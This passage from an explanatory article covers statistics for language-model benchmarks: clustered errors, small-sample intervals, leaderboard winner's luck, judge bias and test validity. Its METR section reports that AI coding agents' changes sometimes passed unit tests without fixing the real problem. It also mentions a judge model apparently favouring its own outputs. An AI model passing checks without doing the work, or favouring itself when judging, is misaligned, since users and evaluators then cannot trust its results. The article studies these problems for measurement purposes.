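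Miller calculated clustered standard errors for single scores of Anthropic models. On DROP, which has many questions per text passage, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, it raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it changed the standard error by only about 10 percent.

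Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect for code by using the public results of 129 systems and repeatedly drawing 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A system's score had a standard deviation of 7.1 points when the tasks were drawn at random from the whole benchmark, and 9.0 points when 20 tasks came from each of two projects. Qiu estimates that a score from such a two-project set is about as precise as one from 26 random tasks.

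The effect was much larger for mathematics problems made from templates by changing names and numbers. The standard deviation was 2.65 points for 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.24 points for 100 problems from 10 templates. With 10 templates, the ordinary 95 percent interval contained the true score only 51 percent of the time. The effect is probably smaller for a gap between two models, because both are tested on the same templates.

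Resampling whole projects, the usual remedy, doesn't work when there are too few of them. With two projects, Qiu's resampled 95 percent intervals contained the true score 53 percent of the time, and with one project they never did, because every resample was the same. Qiu instead estimates the variation between sources from earlier results on the same benchmark and widens the intervals to account for it. For single-attempt pass rates, the widened intervals contained the true score about as often as they should.

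Even a large gain can be hard to confirm with few projects. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two set-ups of the same model as a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, and one solved 17.2 percentage points more tasks. That set-up was better on six projects, worse on none and tied on five. An exact sign test on the projects gives p = 0.03, which rises to 0.0625 after correction for multiple tests. The 95 percent interval from resampling projects, 9.6 to 20.1 points, is well above zero. The sign test is weak here because it does not take into account the size of the gain, but the interval may be too narrow because it is based on only 11 projects.

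### Small benchmarks

Miller calculates confidence intervals by assuming that average scores follow a bell curve, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that this fails on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples.)

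The failure is clearest in extreme cases. If a model passes all 20 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval runs from 100 to 100 percent. The Wilson interval, which many statistics programs include, runs from 84 to 100 percent.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95 percent interval contained the true score 92.5 percent of the time. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the results instead of using a formula, also did badly on small samples. For a single model, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval computed by assuming every pass rate is equally likely and then updating on the results. For paired comparisons, only the Bayesian methods had the right coverage in small samples.

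Their criticism matters more for 20 questions than for 100. An interval with 92.5 percent coverage is only about 10 percent too narrow, a much smaller error than ignoring clusters can cause. This error can still affect a borderline result. The bootstrap would give A and B a p-value of about 0.07, compared with 0.12 from the exact test. The exact test errs in the other direction, since with 20 disagreements it would show a significant difference between equally good models only about 4 percent of the time.

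### Why the leader's score is probably too high

A leaderboard makes many comparisons at once, and luck helps to decide who comes first. If ten models can all solve 75 percent of similar tasks, the one at the top will probably have a score above 75. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how large this effect is for 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified:

1. They drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with replacement, and ranked all the entries on them.
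2. They measured how much higher the winner scored on this redraw than on all 500 tasks.
3. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the results, and scaled the average down because a smaller set of tasks is noisier.

The estimate was 0.9 points, which lowers the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2 to 78.3 percent. In 2025, the top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a leading group that the benchmark can't rank.

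They checked the method by picking a leader on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring it on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the leader's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The correction accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, so it would not remove an advantage that a model gained by training on them.

### Learned metrics and language models as judges

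Learned metrics such as COMET, and language models used as judges, usually score each item separately, and a system's score is the average. Researchers can therefore use the Wilcoxon test, a randomization test or, with several hundred items, a paired t-test. If a judge only picks the better of two outputs, they can use the sign test. Items from the same document still need clustered standard errors, and if a judge's ratings vary between runs, averaging several ratings per item helps.

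All these tests treat the metric's scores as correct. A system tuned to COMET, as many in the 2025 translation competition probably were, can get a higher COMET score on nearly every test set, so its lead would be statistically significant even if its translations were no better. Judges may be biased too, and Claude's high ratings of its own code summaries could be an example.

Adding test items makes the false difference from such a bias look more convincing. Suppose A and B are equally good, but the judge is related to B and rates its outputs two points too high on a scale from 0 to 100. If the difference between A's and B's ratings on the same item has a standard deviation of 20, a typical test on 500 items gives p = 0.025. With 2,000 items, the p-value is about 0.00001.

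A team can check for this bias by having people rate some of the same outputs without knowing which model wrote them, then comparing the judge's score gap between the models with the human raters' gap on each item. If the difference between the two gaps has a standard deviation of 25 points across items, the team needs about 1,200 items for an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point bias. An easier precaution is to add a judge from another developer and a metric that neither system was tuned on, although different judges can share preferences.

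### Would developers accept code that passes the tests?

Unit tests aren't biased toward related models, but they check only what their authors thought of. The research organization METR asked whether software maintainers would accept AI-written changes to their projects' code. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 such changes.

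METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) finds that maintainers would reject roughly half of the pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes to a project) that pass the tests. Maintainers don't always agree on what good code is, so the researchers adjusted for this using reviews of human-written changes. daily.dev's summary of the study, which has the same title, puts the acceptance rate 24 percentage points below the pass rate on average.

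The Decoder reports that the rejections often involved basic functional errors rather than style. Some of the agent's changes passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem, and others broke unrelated code.

The result comes from only four reviewers, and the agents were released between mid-2024 and late 2025, so the share may differ for current models. Unlike human developers, the agents also couldn't revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what agents can do.

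How two models compare depends partly on whether maintainers reject the same share of each model's passing code. Suppose A passes 60 percent of tasks and B passes 64. If maintainers accept half of the passing changes from both, B's lead shrinks from four points to two. If they accept 55 percent of A's and 50 percent of B's, A leads, 33 percent to 32. METR found some evidence, which it considers weaker, that acceptance has improved more slowly than pass rates. If so, part of the improvement between model generations is only in passing tests.

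Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 of these broken, and a review by five software engineers per task found 249. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken.

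Some of the tests require details that the task description does not mention, so they fail correct programs. Others check too little and pass incomplete programs, and the engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks. After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

The best pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, a model with 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have passed them by submitting incomplete programs, by guessing the missing requirements, or by drawing on original solutions seen in training.

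Broken tasks that both models fail have little effect on McNemar's test, because it ignores them. But if one model has memorized more of the projects' code, it can pass broken tasks that the other fails, and the test will count each of these as a win for that model.
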